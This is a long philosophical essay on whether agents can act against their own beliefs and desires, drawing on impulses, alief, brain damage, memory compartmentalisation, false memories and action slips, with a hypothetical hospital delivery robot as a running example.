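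Pollock explains how an agent can have a norm and break it by comparing rational norms to a golfer's knowledge of how to swing a club. The norms describe what the golfer is trying to do, but he sometimes mishits. He can often feel that a stroke has gone wrong, and he corrects the next one. Likewise, people who reason badly can usually recognise the mistake when someone points it out, so Pollock infers that they already knew how to reason correctly. This is persuasive for slips in familiar tasks. But people can also recognise a good proof that they could never have found, so recognising a mistake does not always show that they already knew how to avoid it.

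Pollock also sketches a version of the rationality requirement that impulses do not threaten. On this view, an agent's concepts depend partly on its norms of reasoning. For example, a state represents *red* partly because the agent's norms permit it to infer that something is red from the fact that it looks red. An agent therefore needs suitable norms to have beliefs, but it can break them on a given occasion without losing the beliefs, just as the golfer does not forget how to play when he mishits. This resembles version 4 of the requirement, that a believer must have a rational design. The view needs an account of why an agent still counts as having a norm while breaking it, and a plausible one is that the agent tends to notice and correct its mistakes.

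### Whether an impulsive act is an irrational action

Sloman remarks that a single example is enough to show that something can happen. For instance, one experiment can show that faint light of short wavelength can set off an electric current when bright light of long wavelength does not. But he adds that it may be hard to check that one has described the example correctly. Most of the dispute about impulses is over how to describe them. An opponent can accept that an impulse does not change the agent's beliefs and desires and still deny that the impulse is an action, or that it is irrational.

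Suppose Martin wants above all to keep the peace at a family lunch. When his brother-in-law needles him about his job, Martin snaps, "At least I never went bankrupt." He regrets it before he has finished the sentence.

Martin's outburst was more of an action than a sneeze is, because it drew on knowledge in a way that a sneeze cannot. He chose words in a language that his brother-in-law understands, on the one subject that he knows will hurt him. A flinch is no more an action than a sneeze, and the same may be true of the robot's original swerve. The difference matters to Sloman's argument. Everyone agrees that people with beliefs and desires sneeze at bad moments, so if impulses are not actions, they are not irrational actions, and they do not count against even version 1 of the requirement.

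Alternatively, Martin may have acted rationally on a desire that lasted a second. Sloman himself describes a mechanism for this in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009). He argues that a reflex can be internal, producing a new motive instead of a movement, and that an agent can acquire a motive this way without expecting any reward from satisfying it. The needling may have triggered a desire to wound, which Martin then found an effective way to satisfy.

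Many psychologists contrast a slow system that produces actions done for reasons with a fast one that produces responses out of habit and intuition. Borg doubts that the two systems exist, because the features that are supposed to distinguish them do not always occur together. People answer "20" to "15 + 5" immediately and without effort, but they also reason correctly, and the rules of thumb attributed to the fast system are still rules. She also cites Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that simple rules often do better than more elaborate logical ones. If Borg is right, Martin's quick answer does not show that he answered for no reason.

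If this description were true of all impulses, Sloman's argument would lose its first kind of irrational action, although it would still show that mechanisms other than reasoning can produce desires. A new desire to wound does give Martin a reason to speak, as the ringing phone gave the woman on the platform a reason to stop, but his remark is rational only if that desire outweighs his desire to keep the peace. We need evidence for this other than the remark itself. If a touch on the arm half a second earlier would have stopped him, he probably still wanted peace more; if he would have spoken anyway, perhaps he didn't. Some impulses do seem to involve a brief change in what a person wants most, and acting on those is not irrational in the strict sense.

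In *Arational Actions* (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse argues that not every intentional action is done for a reason. Her examples include people who jump for joy, kick a door that will not open, ruffle the hair of someone they love, or scratch out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. According to her, these people act intentionally and would not have done so without the emotion, but they are not trying to bring anything about. Someone who scratches out the eyes in a photograph need not believe that she is hurting anyone. Hursthouse calls these actions arational because the agent does them for no further reason.

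A defender of belief-desire explanation can point out that the woman wanted to scratch out the eyes and believed that this was how to do it. But this does not connect her action to anything else she wants, so it gives little support to the idea that her actions serve her desires as a whole. Arational actions can also be irrational, although most of Hursthouse's examples are harmless. Someone who kicks a door with a toe she knows is broken has no further reason for the kick and a strong reason against it, so the kick, though arational in its origin, goes against the balance of her beliefs and desires.

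The same can be true of Martin. His remark drew on what he knows, he could have held it back, and it damaged what he wanted most, so it seems right to call it an action against his own reasons. Sloman's argument depends on this description, which requires some explanation of why the remark was Martin's own when it came from a mechanism that bypassed his deliberation. His ability to hold it back is probably the best explanation available. The robot in its original form has no such ability, so it is a poor example of irrational action, though it illustrates well how beliefs survive an impulse. Like any single irrational action, Martin's remark refutes only version 1.

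### Sugar with a poison label

Experiments offer some evidence that people can act against a belief they plainly have. In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) had participants watch an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. The participants themselves then labelled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide". They were less willing to drink sugar water made with sugar from the bottle labelled "sodium cyanide". Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990) found a similar reluctance when the label stated that the contents were *not* sodium cyanide.

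The participants had seen where the sugar came from and had chosen which bottle got which label, so they had every reason to believe that both bottles were safe. Someone who really thought a bottle contained cyanide would refuse to touch it and stop anyone else from drinking it, rather than just rate it a little lower.

In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler explains such cases by what she calls aliefs, which are automatic, associative responses that combine a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. The cyanide label might set off the idea of poison, a touch of dread and a tendency to draw back in someone who firmly believes that the bottle contains sugar. Gendler's best-known example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where visitors tremble at the drop although they would not have stepped onto the glass if they had thought it unsafe. Unlike beliefs, which change in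 response to evidence, aliefs change mainly through habit. The robot's reflex is the nearest thing it has to an alief, and its entry about balloons is the belief.

Eric Mandelbaum's *Against Alief* (2013) questions whether this is a new kind of state. Mandelbaum argues that aliefs can explain what people do only if their contents are much like those of beliefs, in which case they may simply be beliefs. If so, the participants believed both that the bottle was safe and that it was not, and their reluctance fitted the second belief. Their beliefs would be contradictory, and it would be less clear that they acted against them. But this makes it hard to explain why they kept believing, without evidence, that the bottle contained poison, and why they were only somewhat reluctant to drink.

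A simpler objection is that the participants may have done nothing irrational. Both bottles contained the same sugar, so choosing the one with the pleasant label had no downside and avoided a small shudder. Borg argues that participants in such experiments often respond sensibly to what an experimenter's words suggest, and asking people how willing they are to drink something may sound like asking how they feel. To show that people act against their own reasons, an experiment would need to give them a stronger reason to drink from the cyanide bottle, for example by paying them more than avoiding the shudder is worth to them. Participants who still refused, and who agreed that they were turning down easy money, would be much better examples of people acting against their own reasons.

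Jane Risen argues in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016) that noticing an error and correcting it are separate steps, and that people sometimes notice that an intuition makes no sense and go along with it anyway, which she calls acquiescence. On a common model of fast and slow thinking, by contrast, the slow system corrects an intuition when the person becomes aware that it is wrong. Acquiescence fits Pollock's account of irrationality quite well, except that Pollock's agents have difficulty overriding a module, while Risen's may not try.

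### Utilisation behaviour and the anarchic hand

Brain damage can weaken a person's control over such responses much more severely. In 1983 the neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal lobe damage who picked up and used whatever objects he put in front of them, a pattern he named utilisation behaviour. A patient already wearing spectacles might put a second pair on over them. When Lhermitte asked why, patients said he had held the objects out to them and they thought they had to use them.

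If that answer is accurate, the patients acted rationally on a false belief about what the doctor wanted. Shallice, Burgess, Schon and colleagues (1989), in *The Origins of Utilization Behaviour*, tried to exclude this possibility. They observed a patient who used objects lying nearby, though nobody had offered them to him and he was supposed to be doing something else. They proposed that familiar objects trigger routines for using them, and that the damaged system normally holds those routines back. Such a patient evidently still knows what spectacles and playing cards are for, since he uses them correctly. It is less clear that he has a desire his action goes against. If he had no wish to leave the cards alone, picking them up was pointless but not irrational in the strict sense.

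People with an anarchic hand do have such a wish. In *The Anarchic Hand* (2005), the neuropsychologist Sergio Della Sala describes a woman at dinner whose left hand, to her dismay, picked up some leftover fish bones and put them in her mouth. While she was begging it to behave, it grabbed her brother's ice cream. Her right hand intervened, and the ice cream fell on the floor. She apologised and blamed her left hand.

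Her dismay, her apology and what her other hand did all show what she believed and wanted while the left hand was moving. The left hand's movements were far more elaborate than a flinch, but she disowned them completely, and most people would agree that she did not take the ice cream. Skilled movement towards a goal therefore does not prove that the person is acting. Lhermitte's patients accept that they used the spectacles, but it is hard to find a desire of theirs that this went against. Martin, who had no brain damage, is a better example of an irrational agent than either, because he said the words himself and had wanted all through lunch not to say anything like them.

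## Corrupted memory

Martin's outburst left his beliefs and desires unchanged, but damage to memory may alter an agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that acts on a false memory may be no more irrational than the drinker who mistook petrol for gin. To show that corrupted memory can make an agent act irrationally, we need a case in which the damage leaves the relevant beliefs and desires intact but disrupts how the agent uses them.

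### Four kinds of damage

Suppose the hospital robot is again at the pharmacy with the insulin for Ward 4, and both routes are open, 60 metres by the east corridor and 100 by the west. The ward door is locked, so the planner has added a subgoal to the goal list to fetch an access card from the security desk, 40 metres away in the opposite direction. A link connects this subgoal to the delivery, so that the planner can delete the subgoal if the delivery no longer requires it. A nurse then props the door open and messages the robot to say so. The robot records that the door is open, and the planner should now delete the subgoal and send the robot straight down the east corridor.

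| Damage | What the fault does | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A changed fact | Changes the east corridor from "open" to "closed" in the map | Takes the west corridor |
| A lost fact | Removes the east corridor from the map | Takes the west corridor |
| A broken link | Disconnects "fetch the card" from the delivery | Fetches the card before delivering the insulin |
| Contradictory records | Adds a second entry for the east corridor, so that the planner finds "open" when it plans deliveries and "closed" when it plans laundry runs | Takes the east corridor with insulin and the west corridor with laundry |

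The changed fact leads only to error. The robot takes 40 seconds longer than it needs to, but it has chosen the best route given its map. A fault in the goal list can have a similar result. If "insulin to Ward 4" became "insulin to Ward 14", the robot would go to Ward 14, acting sensibly on the desire it now has.

If the fault erases the entry for the shorter route, the result is also only an error, because the robot then knows of no other route. But a fault could instead damage the index that the planner uses to search the map, so that the planner finds the entry on some days and not on others. When the search fails, the robot goes west although its memory still contains the shorter route, and it is in the same position as Fred when he forgets his umbrella. The robot still has the belief in the sense used so far, because the entry can guide what it does and on some days does so. Going west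 goes against that belief. If the search failed every day, it would be hard to see why the entry should count as a belief.

The broken link is the clearest case of irrational action. The robot delays the insulin by 80 seconds to fetch a card, although its own records show that the door is open and that it needs the card only for locked doors. If an engineer repaired the link, the planner would drop the errand immediately. This is evidence against the objection that the robot now wants the card for its own sake, as a miser wants money, since reminding a miser what money is for seldom stops him hoarding it.

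The contradictory records make the robot's beliefs inconsistent, but it is less clear that they make its actions irrational. Its beliefs do not favour either corridor, so neither trip clearly goes against them. But suppose the robot is 30 metres down the east corridor with the insulin when the planner checks the route again and happens to find "closed". The robot turns round and goes west, travelling 30 + 30 + 100 = 160 metres. Each decision fits the entry the planner was using, but the whole journey is a bad one according to both entries, because the robot should have carried on if the corridor is open and gone west from the start if it is closed. Someone who turned back because of a new sign would walk just as far without being irrational, but the robot has learnt nothing new.

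### Beliefs in separate files

People also fail to recall beliefs they have. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains these failures with a model of memory from psychology, which he thinks is already part of common sense. In this model, a person uses only a small part of what she remembers at any moment. That part is in short-term memory, which holds about six items and loses each within half a minute unless she repeats it. Everything else is in long-term memory, which has no practical limit. She recalls a belief by copying it from long-term to short-term memory. Only then can she reason from it, compare it with other beliefs or act on it, though she need not be conscious of doing so. For example, a driver deep in conversation still uses what she knows about the road.

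Long-term memory is too large to search item by item. Cherniak compares it to a filing system with files inside files, which a person searches by following links between items. A person can draw a conclusion from two beliefs only when both come to mind together, and this is less likely when the beliefs are in different files.

Cherniak's first example comes from the history of medicine. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release a substance that stops bacteria from growing. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the belief about moulds under practical advice on contamination and the belief about clear spots under microbiological theory. These scientists missed a great opportunity,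 but it would be harsh to call them irrational. Their two beliefs suggested a hypothesis worth testing but did not entail it. A scientist who threw away a mouldy dish because she wanted a clean one was doing what her beliefs and desires favoured.

Cherniak's example of Smith is better evidence of irrational action. Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lit match near it and looks inside. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match is burning, since he would not touch the tip, and he does not want to die. According to Cherniak, Smith needed light, so he searched his beliefs about means of illumination, but his belief about petrol was filed under means of ignition. Taken together, his beliefs and desires overwhelmingly favour keeping the match away from the tank. He is not akratic, because he never judged that he had better not look. He also lacks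 the excuse of Oscar, the safety engineer whose data entailed a danger that nobody could yet have proved, because almost any adult could make the inference that Smith missed.

Cherniak rejects the alternative explanation that Smith did not believe, as he held up the match, that it could ignite anything. If we accepted it, we would have to say the same whenever someone fails to use a belief. A person who acts on a belief in the morning, overlooks it at noon and acts on it again in the evening would have changed her mind twice. It is simpler to say that she had the belief all day and failed to recall it at noon.

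Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, raises a more general doubt by arguing that if believing something requires a special relation to a mental representation of it, then there are no stored beliefs. Smith might then have had no belief about petrol at the crucial moment, and ignorance would explain the explosion. But we can credit Smith with the belief without supposing that he had stored a copy of it, as long as it could easily have guided what he did. If a friend had shouted "Petrol!", Smith would presumably have pulled the match away at once, without needing to be taught that petrol burns.

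The psychologist W. J. McGuire studied a gentler version of this test. He proposed that merely asking people to state logically related beliefs makes them notice inconsistencies and correct some of them, and he called this the Socratic effect. Cherniak thinks something like it must happen in any creature with a memory like ours. Beliefs that stay in long-term memory cannot correct one another, so if people did not notice contradictions between beliefs they had in mind together, contradictions would build up until people were too irrational to count as believers.

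This also explains why we judge people more strictly on the beliefs they are currently considering. During a long proof, Jones may show that *a* = *b* and later that *b* = *c*, and then be unable to work out whether *a* = *c*. We can easily accept that he believes both results and has failed to think of them together. If someone pointed out both results and he still could not see that *a* = *c*, we would suspect that he had not understood the question.

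### Why some inconsistency is normal

Dividing a large memory into files makes it usable, though the division may look like a defect. Suppose a woman has 10,000 beliefs in 100 files of 100 each. Checking a new belief against all of them would take 10,000 comparisons, whereas checking it against one file takes only 100. However, she will miss most contradictions between files. Her 10,000 beliefs form about 50 million pairs, and fewer than half a million of these are within a single file. If she compared beliefs only within files, she would never compare the other 99 per cent of pairs.

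Larger files would let Smith catch more contradictions but would take longer to search. Cherniak concludes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." He claims only that a creature with a large memory and little time must divide its beliefs into files in some such way, not that people divide them in the best possible way. Smith's mistake is irrational considered by itself, but a good system of memory will sometimes produce mistakes of this kind.

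If a person's memory were divided into too many small, sealed files, her supposed beliefs would break up into unrelated fragments. If it were divided into a few large ones, she might seem to have a split personality, with a separate set of beliefs for each type of situation. A memory with a reasonable number of files could still fail because related beliefs were never in the same one. Cherniak thinks that in all these cases the person could have too little rationality for a single system of beliefs, so his model still needs the minimal rationality condition.

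The model also helps with the preface paradox. It seems sensible to believe that some of one's beliefs are false, but adding that belief guarantees that they cannot all be true. Suppose each of the woman's 10,000 beliefs has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 22,000. Cherniak argues that she should accept that some are false, because so large a set is very likely to be inconsistent already and adding one more inconsistency does little harm. Someone who had only one belief and added that it was false would be plainly irrational. An interpreter who assumed that every believer aims at perfect consistency would miss this difference.

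### False memories and retracted facts

Human memory is less faithful than a filing system at returning what was put into it. Cherniak mentions theories on which people reconstruct an event from a few stored fragments. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) report a suggestion that psychologists keep the storehouse picture of memory for memory loss, and for memory distortion use one based on how well memories match what happened.

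In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) produced distorted memories using only lists of words. In their first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words each. The words in each list were all associated with one word that was not on it. For example, one list included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". After each list, the students wrote down the words they remembered, having been told not to guess. They recalled 65 per cent of the words they had heard, and they wrote down the missing word for 40 per cent of the lists. Other wrong words appeared for only 14 per cent of the lists, so the students were not guessing freely.

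The students then rated how sure they were that they had heard various words. They said they had heard 86 per cent of the tested words that had been on the lists and 84 per cent of the missing words, but only 2 per cent of unrelated words. For the missing words, they were certain more than half the time.

In a second experiment, with 30 students and longer lists, false recall rose to 55 per cent. Roediger and McDermott also asked the students whether they vividly remembered hearing each word they accepted or merely knew that it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, the students said they vividly remembered hearing 72 per cent of the missing words they accepted, the same share as for words they had actually heard.

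The effect probably depends on the associations people use to find things in memory. James Deese, who devised the method in 1959, found that people wrongly recalled a list's missing word more often when the words on the list more often brought it to mind for other people (a correlation of 0.87). Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to produce the effect and found that some worked much better than others. If a list of words about rest makes someone think of sleep, the link that could help her find a relevant belief can also lead her to "remember" a word she never heard.

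A student who writes "sleep" is not acting irrationally, because she wants to write down the words she heard and believes that "sleep" was one of them. Her false memory resembles the robot's altered map, except that her memory may have been working normally. The experiments are good evidence that a healthy memory can produce confident false beliefs, but they don't provide evidence that people act against their beliefs.

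People who continue to rely on a retracted fact come closer to doing that. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that there had been cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. The participants then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many blamed the paint or the gas, including people who could report the correction when asked. Participants relied on the retracted fact less if the messages gave another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

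On one interpretation, these people are like the robot with two entries for the same corridor. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind, and a question about corrections brings the empty closet to mind. If they believed that the closet was empty and wanted to answer accurately, blaming the paint went against their beliefs and desires. But some of them may have remembered the correction without believing it, because paint and gas would explain the explosions, an empty closet would not, and first reports are sometimes right. Those participants would have answered rationally. One could tell the two groups apart by asking each participant, immediately after the answer, whether there was any paint in the closet. Someone who said "no, of course not" and withdrew the answer probably believed the correction all along.

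Asking a person about an inconsistency may not always help her remove it. Stephens (2014) argues in *Framing the web* that people can revise their beliefs in the time available only by relying on specialised mechanisms, each of which uses a small part of the available information. He thinks this will leave people with some beliefs they practically cannot revise and some inconsistencies they cannot remove, and he cites research on memory distortion in support. This goes further than Cherniak, whose examples are mostly of people who would correct themselves if they thought of the relevant beliefs together. If Stephens is right, an agent can keep a contradiction for life even if it reasons well from the beliefs it has in mind.

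### Mrs T

Memory loss can also remove a belief while leaving the person able to state it. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, describes Mrs T, a woman his family employed when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she often talked about it and its effects on politics. She began to lose her memory in her seventies. In the last weeks of her life she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but when Stich asked, she did not know whether McKinley was alive or dead, and she could not say what an assassination was, whether people die from it, or what dying was.

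Stich says that nearly everyone he has asked agrees that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. He uses her case against theories that identify a belief by its potential to interact with other mental states. He supposes that her reasoning was unimpaired and that her illness erased stored sentences one by one until "McKinley was assassinated" was almost the only one left. That sentence would have kept its potential, because if someone restored the others, it would interact with them as before. These theories therefore imply that she still had the belief.

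Mrs T poses a problem for the definition of belief as a state that *can* guide what an agent does. Her stored sentence could guide her only if someone restored her knowledge of death and killing. The robot with the oversensitive reflex, by contrast, needed a repair but no new knowledge. This suggests that an agent has had a belief all along if removing an obstacle is enough to let the record guide action as it should, but not if the agent would first have to relearn what the record is about.

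This test gives a different answer from Stich's about another of his examples. He imagines Dave, who keeps all his stored sentences but loses the ability to make one kind of inference after another. Eventually Dave affirms "If it's raining, then I should take my umbrella" but, on learning that it is raining, does not conclude that he should take it. Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave no longer believes the conditional. By the test, Dave still believes it, because repairing his reasoning would let him use it again without teaching him anything about rain. Stich warns that intuitions about such cases shift with how one asks the question. He also notes that we readily say a turkey believes it is about to be fed, although Dave probably reasons more like us than the turkey does.

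Mrs T's case supports Davidson's holism, but not his further step from holism to the claim that believers must be rational. In Stich's version, she reasoned as well as ever. She did not infer that McKinley was dead because she lacked the other belief she needed, that assassinated people die, and it was quite reasonable of her to say that she didn't know.

One reply is that Mrs T still believed something, though less than before. A child who has heard that *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup> may believe the equation is true without understanding it, and Mrs T may similarly have believed that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" was true. This is plausible, but it means she had lost her original belief. In the conversation Stich reports, she asked "Who?" when he asked whether McKinley was alive, so it is doubtful how much she still believed about McKinley himself.

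The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the holism that Mrs T's case seems to support. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor thought that holism threatened the laws of psychology and led to relativism. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, explains Fodor's slippery-slope argument. If some related beliefs help to fix what a belief is about, and there is no principled way to say which ones, then all of them do. No two people share all their related beliefs, so no two people would believe the same thing, and a general psychology of belief would be practically useless. Fodor held instead that a concept gets its content from its connection to what it represents, independently of other concepts. If so, Mrs T could have kept the concept of assassination after forgetting everything she knew about assassinations. But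 if she could no longer tell the living from the dead, it is hard to see what connection to assassinations her concept could still have had.

Senor points out that one can also accept that a belief requires some related beliefs but deny that it requires all of them. Perhaps a person cannot believe that McKinley was assassinated without some idea of death, but can believe it without knowing who became president next. This seems the most natural view. Nobody has supplied a rule that separates the essential beliefs from the rest, but there could still be a difference without a sharp line between them.

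Patients with semantic dementia give some reason to expect a gradual loss. McCaffrey (2015) explains that they lose the meanings of words and objects, while their speech and their memory of their own lives remain fairly intact. A patient shown a picture of a duck may at first say only that it is a bird, and later know only that it is an animal. Mrs T presumably went through similar stages. If she had set out to post McKinley a birthday card early in her illness, while she still knew he was dead, she could have been acting against that belief. By the end, she had lost the belief and so could not act against it.

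## Distraction while a plan is being carried out

An agent can have a sound plan, accurate memories and an unchanged goal, and still go wrong because something interrupts it. Suppose the hospital robot has another box of insulin to take to Ward 4, and its planner has divided the delivery into four steps:

1. Load the insulin at the pharmacy.
2. Collect a cold pack from the storeroom next door.
3. Go down the east corridor and turn left at the junction for Ward 4.
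4. Hand the insulin to a nurse.

The planner's workspace holds one plan at a time and a marker showing which step comes next. The robot has just loaded the insulin when a visitor shouts that she can't find the café. Because she is loud, the robot gives her request a strength of 8. This exceeds the attention filter's threshold of 7, so the planner stops work on the delivery and spends four seconds working out a route to the café. The route replaces the delivery plan and its marker. "Insulin to Ward 4" is still at the top of the goal list, so the planner reconstructs the four steps, but it has to guess which ones the robot has already done.

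| What goes wrong | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| The planner puts the marker one step too far on. | Sets off for Ward 4 without a cold pack |
| The planner puts the marker one step too far back. | Loads a second box of insulin |
| A visitor interrupts at the junction instead, and a practised routine steers the wheels while the planner is busy. | Turns right for Ward 2, where it makes most of its deliveries |

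Whether the robot acts against its beliefs depends on what else it has recorded. If the marker was its only record of what it had done, a misplaced marker is a false belief, and leaving without the cold pack is an error like those caused by corrupted memory. But if it also keeps a list of what is in its tray, and the list shows insulin and no cold pack, then leaving goes against something it still believes. The wrong turn is the clearest case of acting against a belief, because the map shows Ward 4 on the left and nothing in the robot's memory suggests otherwise.

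### Why no threshold is right

In *Mental Perturbance* (2020), Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska call a motive's power to get past the filter its insistence. In their architecture, which develops Sloman's, a fast mechanism sets a motive's insistence by estimating how important and urgent the motive is. A hungry agent that finds a rare source of energy will usually consider approaching it, but if the agent is under attack, the filter's threshold may be so high that the agent never considers it.

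Suppose the robot receives 200 trivial requests and 10 emergencies in a month of deliveries. It rates most emergencies higher than most trivial requests, but the ratings overlap because some visitors shout when they ask about the café and some patients are too weak to call loudly.

| Threshold | Trivial requests that interrupt | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | 3 |
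| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

If a nurse usually deals with a missed emergency anyway, missing one might be only as bad as ten needless interruptions. The total harm at a threshold of 7 is then 10 + 3 × 10 = 40, the lowest in the table, compared with 50 at 5 and 71 at 9. If missing an emergency were twice as bad, 5 would be the best setting.

More accurate ratings would reduce the overlap, but they would take more thought. As Beaudoin and colleagues point out, the filter exists to protect deliberation, so the mechanism that rates motives has to use rough rules rather than deliberate. If the planner had to consider each request to rate it, every request would interrupt planning. The filter could use several rules instead of a single number, and a parent may learn to let through any sign of danger to her child, but these rules would also produce errors.

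This argument shows that a limited agent will sometimes be interrupted needlessly, but not that it must lose its place when interrupted. A genuine emergency could make the robot lose its place just as easily as a question about the café. An engineer could largely solve the problem by making the robot save its marker to long-term memory before switching tasks. This would take a little time at every interruption, which might matter in an emergency but rarely otherwise. So losing one's place does not seem to be one of the limitations that Sloman thinks may be unavoidable in an agent with human strengths.

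### Perturbance

Some motives return however often the agent dismisses them. Suppose a faulty sensor keeps producing a request to recharge, with an insistence of 10, although the battery is full. The planner checks the battery and rejects the request, but it returns a minute later. If the robot also has a meta-management component that can lower the insistence of a rejected motive by 2, the request returns with an insistence of 8, which is still above the threshold of 7, and interrupts again.

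Beaudoin introduced the term "perturbance" in 1994 for states like this. A person is in this state when insistent motives tend to disrupt or influence her deliberation, and would tend to even if she tried to prevent it. Sloman and Croucher had described the same state in 1981 under the name "emotion", and Sloman later called it "tertiary emotion". Beaudoin wanted a technical term because researchers could not agree about what emotions are.

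Perturbance is a disposition, so a motive can be insistent even when it isn't disrupting anything. It may also affect the person's thinking without interrupting it, by using up some of her attention or making her think more slowly or cautiously about something else. Beaudoin and colleagues compare perturbance to thrashing, in which a computer with too many tasks and too few resources gets little useful work done. Nobody designs a computer to thrash, and on their account perturbance is likewise a side effect of mechanisms that have a function, with no function of its own.

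The main examples are grief and limerence, the early phase of romantic love in which a person cannot stop thinking about someone. One person in this state wrote in a diary that every thought led back to the beloved, however hard they tried to direct it elsewhere. A motive can also be insistent when it is neither important nor urgent and has little influence on behaviour. An extreme example is a tune that keeps running through someone's head.

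Perturbance is not in itself an irrational action. Someone who wants to think about her accounts but keeps thinking about a man she met isn't doing anything against her desires, unless having a thought counts as an action. But her beliefs and desires only partly explain why she can't concentrate. A full explanation must also describe the mechanism that lets some motives draw her attention against her wishes.

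### Slips in diaries and in the laboratory

Psychologists use the term "action slips" for mistakes like the robot's wrong turn. The psychologist James Reason, in *Actions Not as Planned* (1979), had 35 volunteers record their slips in diaries for two weeks. They recorded more than 400, about a dozen each. In about 40 per cent of them, the person had forgotten what she intended or what she had already done, as when someone fills a teapot that she has just filled. In another 20 per cent, she had failed to check her progress at a crucial point. One volunteer, on his way to get the car out, put on boots and a gardening jacket as if to work in the garden.

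Mylopoulos (2021), in *Oops! I Did it Again*, reports an estimate from Reason's later work that habit intrusions make up to 40 per cent of slips. The two 40 per cent figures can't be added because they come from different ways of classifying slips. Diaries also include only the slips that people notice and remember to write down, and they don't show how often the same people did the same things correctly.

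Experiments can measure how often people make slips, but slips are rare in familiar tasks. In one earlier experiment on interruptions, each participant had to make 50 cups of coffee to produce enough mistakes to analyse. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) uses a task designed to produce more of them. In the experiment, 300 students repeated seven steps in the order of the letters in "UNRAVEL", returning to U after L. At each step, they answered a different question about a letter and a digit on a screen. For U, they said whether one of the characters was underlined or in italics, and for N, whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet.

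After every six steps or so, a box appeared and the students had to type a few characters into it, then resume where they had left off. The interruption took 4.4 seconds on average for 200 students and 2.8 seconds for the other 100.

| Average interruption | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step over the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

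The interruptions made students lose their place but did not make them worse at answering the questions. The shorter interruption took no longer than an ordinary step, so time alone cannot explain its effect. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step makes the next easier to recall, and that attending to something else removes this benefit. After the shorter interruptions, the students resumed as quickly as usual, so they apparently did not stop to work out where they were.

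In 2017 the same three researchers published *Effects of Interruption Length on Procedural Errors*, which found that longer interruptions caused more mistakes in the order of steps but again no more mistakes within a step. Interruptions may disrupt other kinds of task less. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that interrupting people while they gathered information for a choice did not make their choices worse overall. This may be because someone making a choice needs to remember the information but not exactly where she was in a sequence.

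The students all knew the order of the steps, since they could spell the word, and presumably they wanted to follow it. They may still have been acting on their beliefs when they slipped. Altmann and colleagues take each response to reveal which step the student *thought* was correct. A student who goes straight from U to R may believe that she has already done N, in which case R is a sensible next step. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, as one would expect if they had forgotten doing it. So although these experiments are strong evidence that distraction causes slips, they do little to show that the slips are irrational.

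### Knowing a rule and neglecting it

A false belief about one's place in a sequence cannot explain every failure of this kind. In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996), the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues showed participants a rapid series of side-by-side pairs of characters and asked them to read out the letters on one side only. Towards the end of each series a sign appeared. A plus meant they should read from the right for the rest of the series, and a minus meant the left. Some participants kept reading from the same side whatever the sign, although they could state the rule correctly when asked. Duncan called this goal neglect, and it was common among people with frontal lobe damage and among healthy people with low scores on a test of general intelligence.

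If these participants knew that a minus meant "left" and wanted to follow the instructions, then staying on the right went against what they believed and wanted. One might object that they had not noticed the sign, or that the rule did not come to mind when it appeared. The second is probably true, but they still had the belief and failed to use it, like Smith, who knew that petrol burns but did not think of it as he held up his match.

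Goal neglect involves more than distraction, however. In *Goal Neglect and Spearman's g* (2008), Duncan and his colleagues found that neglect depended on how complex the instructions were as a whole. Making one part of a task more demanding did not make people neglect another part. They proposed that people build a model of a new task from its instructions, and that parts of a complicated model can drop out. The person would then have gone wrong in setting up the task, whereas the robot set up its task correctly and lost its place later.

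A simpler experiment comes closer to ordinary absent-mindedness. Mylopoulos describes a task from a 1999 study by Tom Manly and colleagues, in which participants press a key each time a digit appears, unless it is 3. The rule is easy to understand, yet people sometimes press the key for a 3. Those who did so more often also reported more slips in everyday life. This connection weakened when the researchers changed the task to require less sustained attention, even though participants still had to hold back at each 3. This suggests that people slip mainly because their attention drifts, and less because they are bad at stopping themselves. But a key press that takes a fraction of a second may be closer to a reflex than to an action, so it is not an ideal example of irrationality either.

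### Is a slip irrational?

Not every failure to do what one intends is a slip. Mylopoulos would say that a pedestrian who is lost in thought and misses the green light has failed to act on her intention to cross but has not slipped, because a slip involves carrying out an intention wrongly. A beginner who attempts a cartwheel and ends up in a handstand has not slipped either, because people slip only when doing things they know well how to do.

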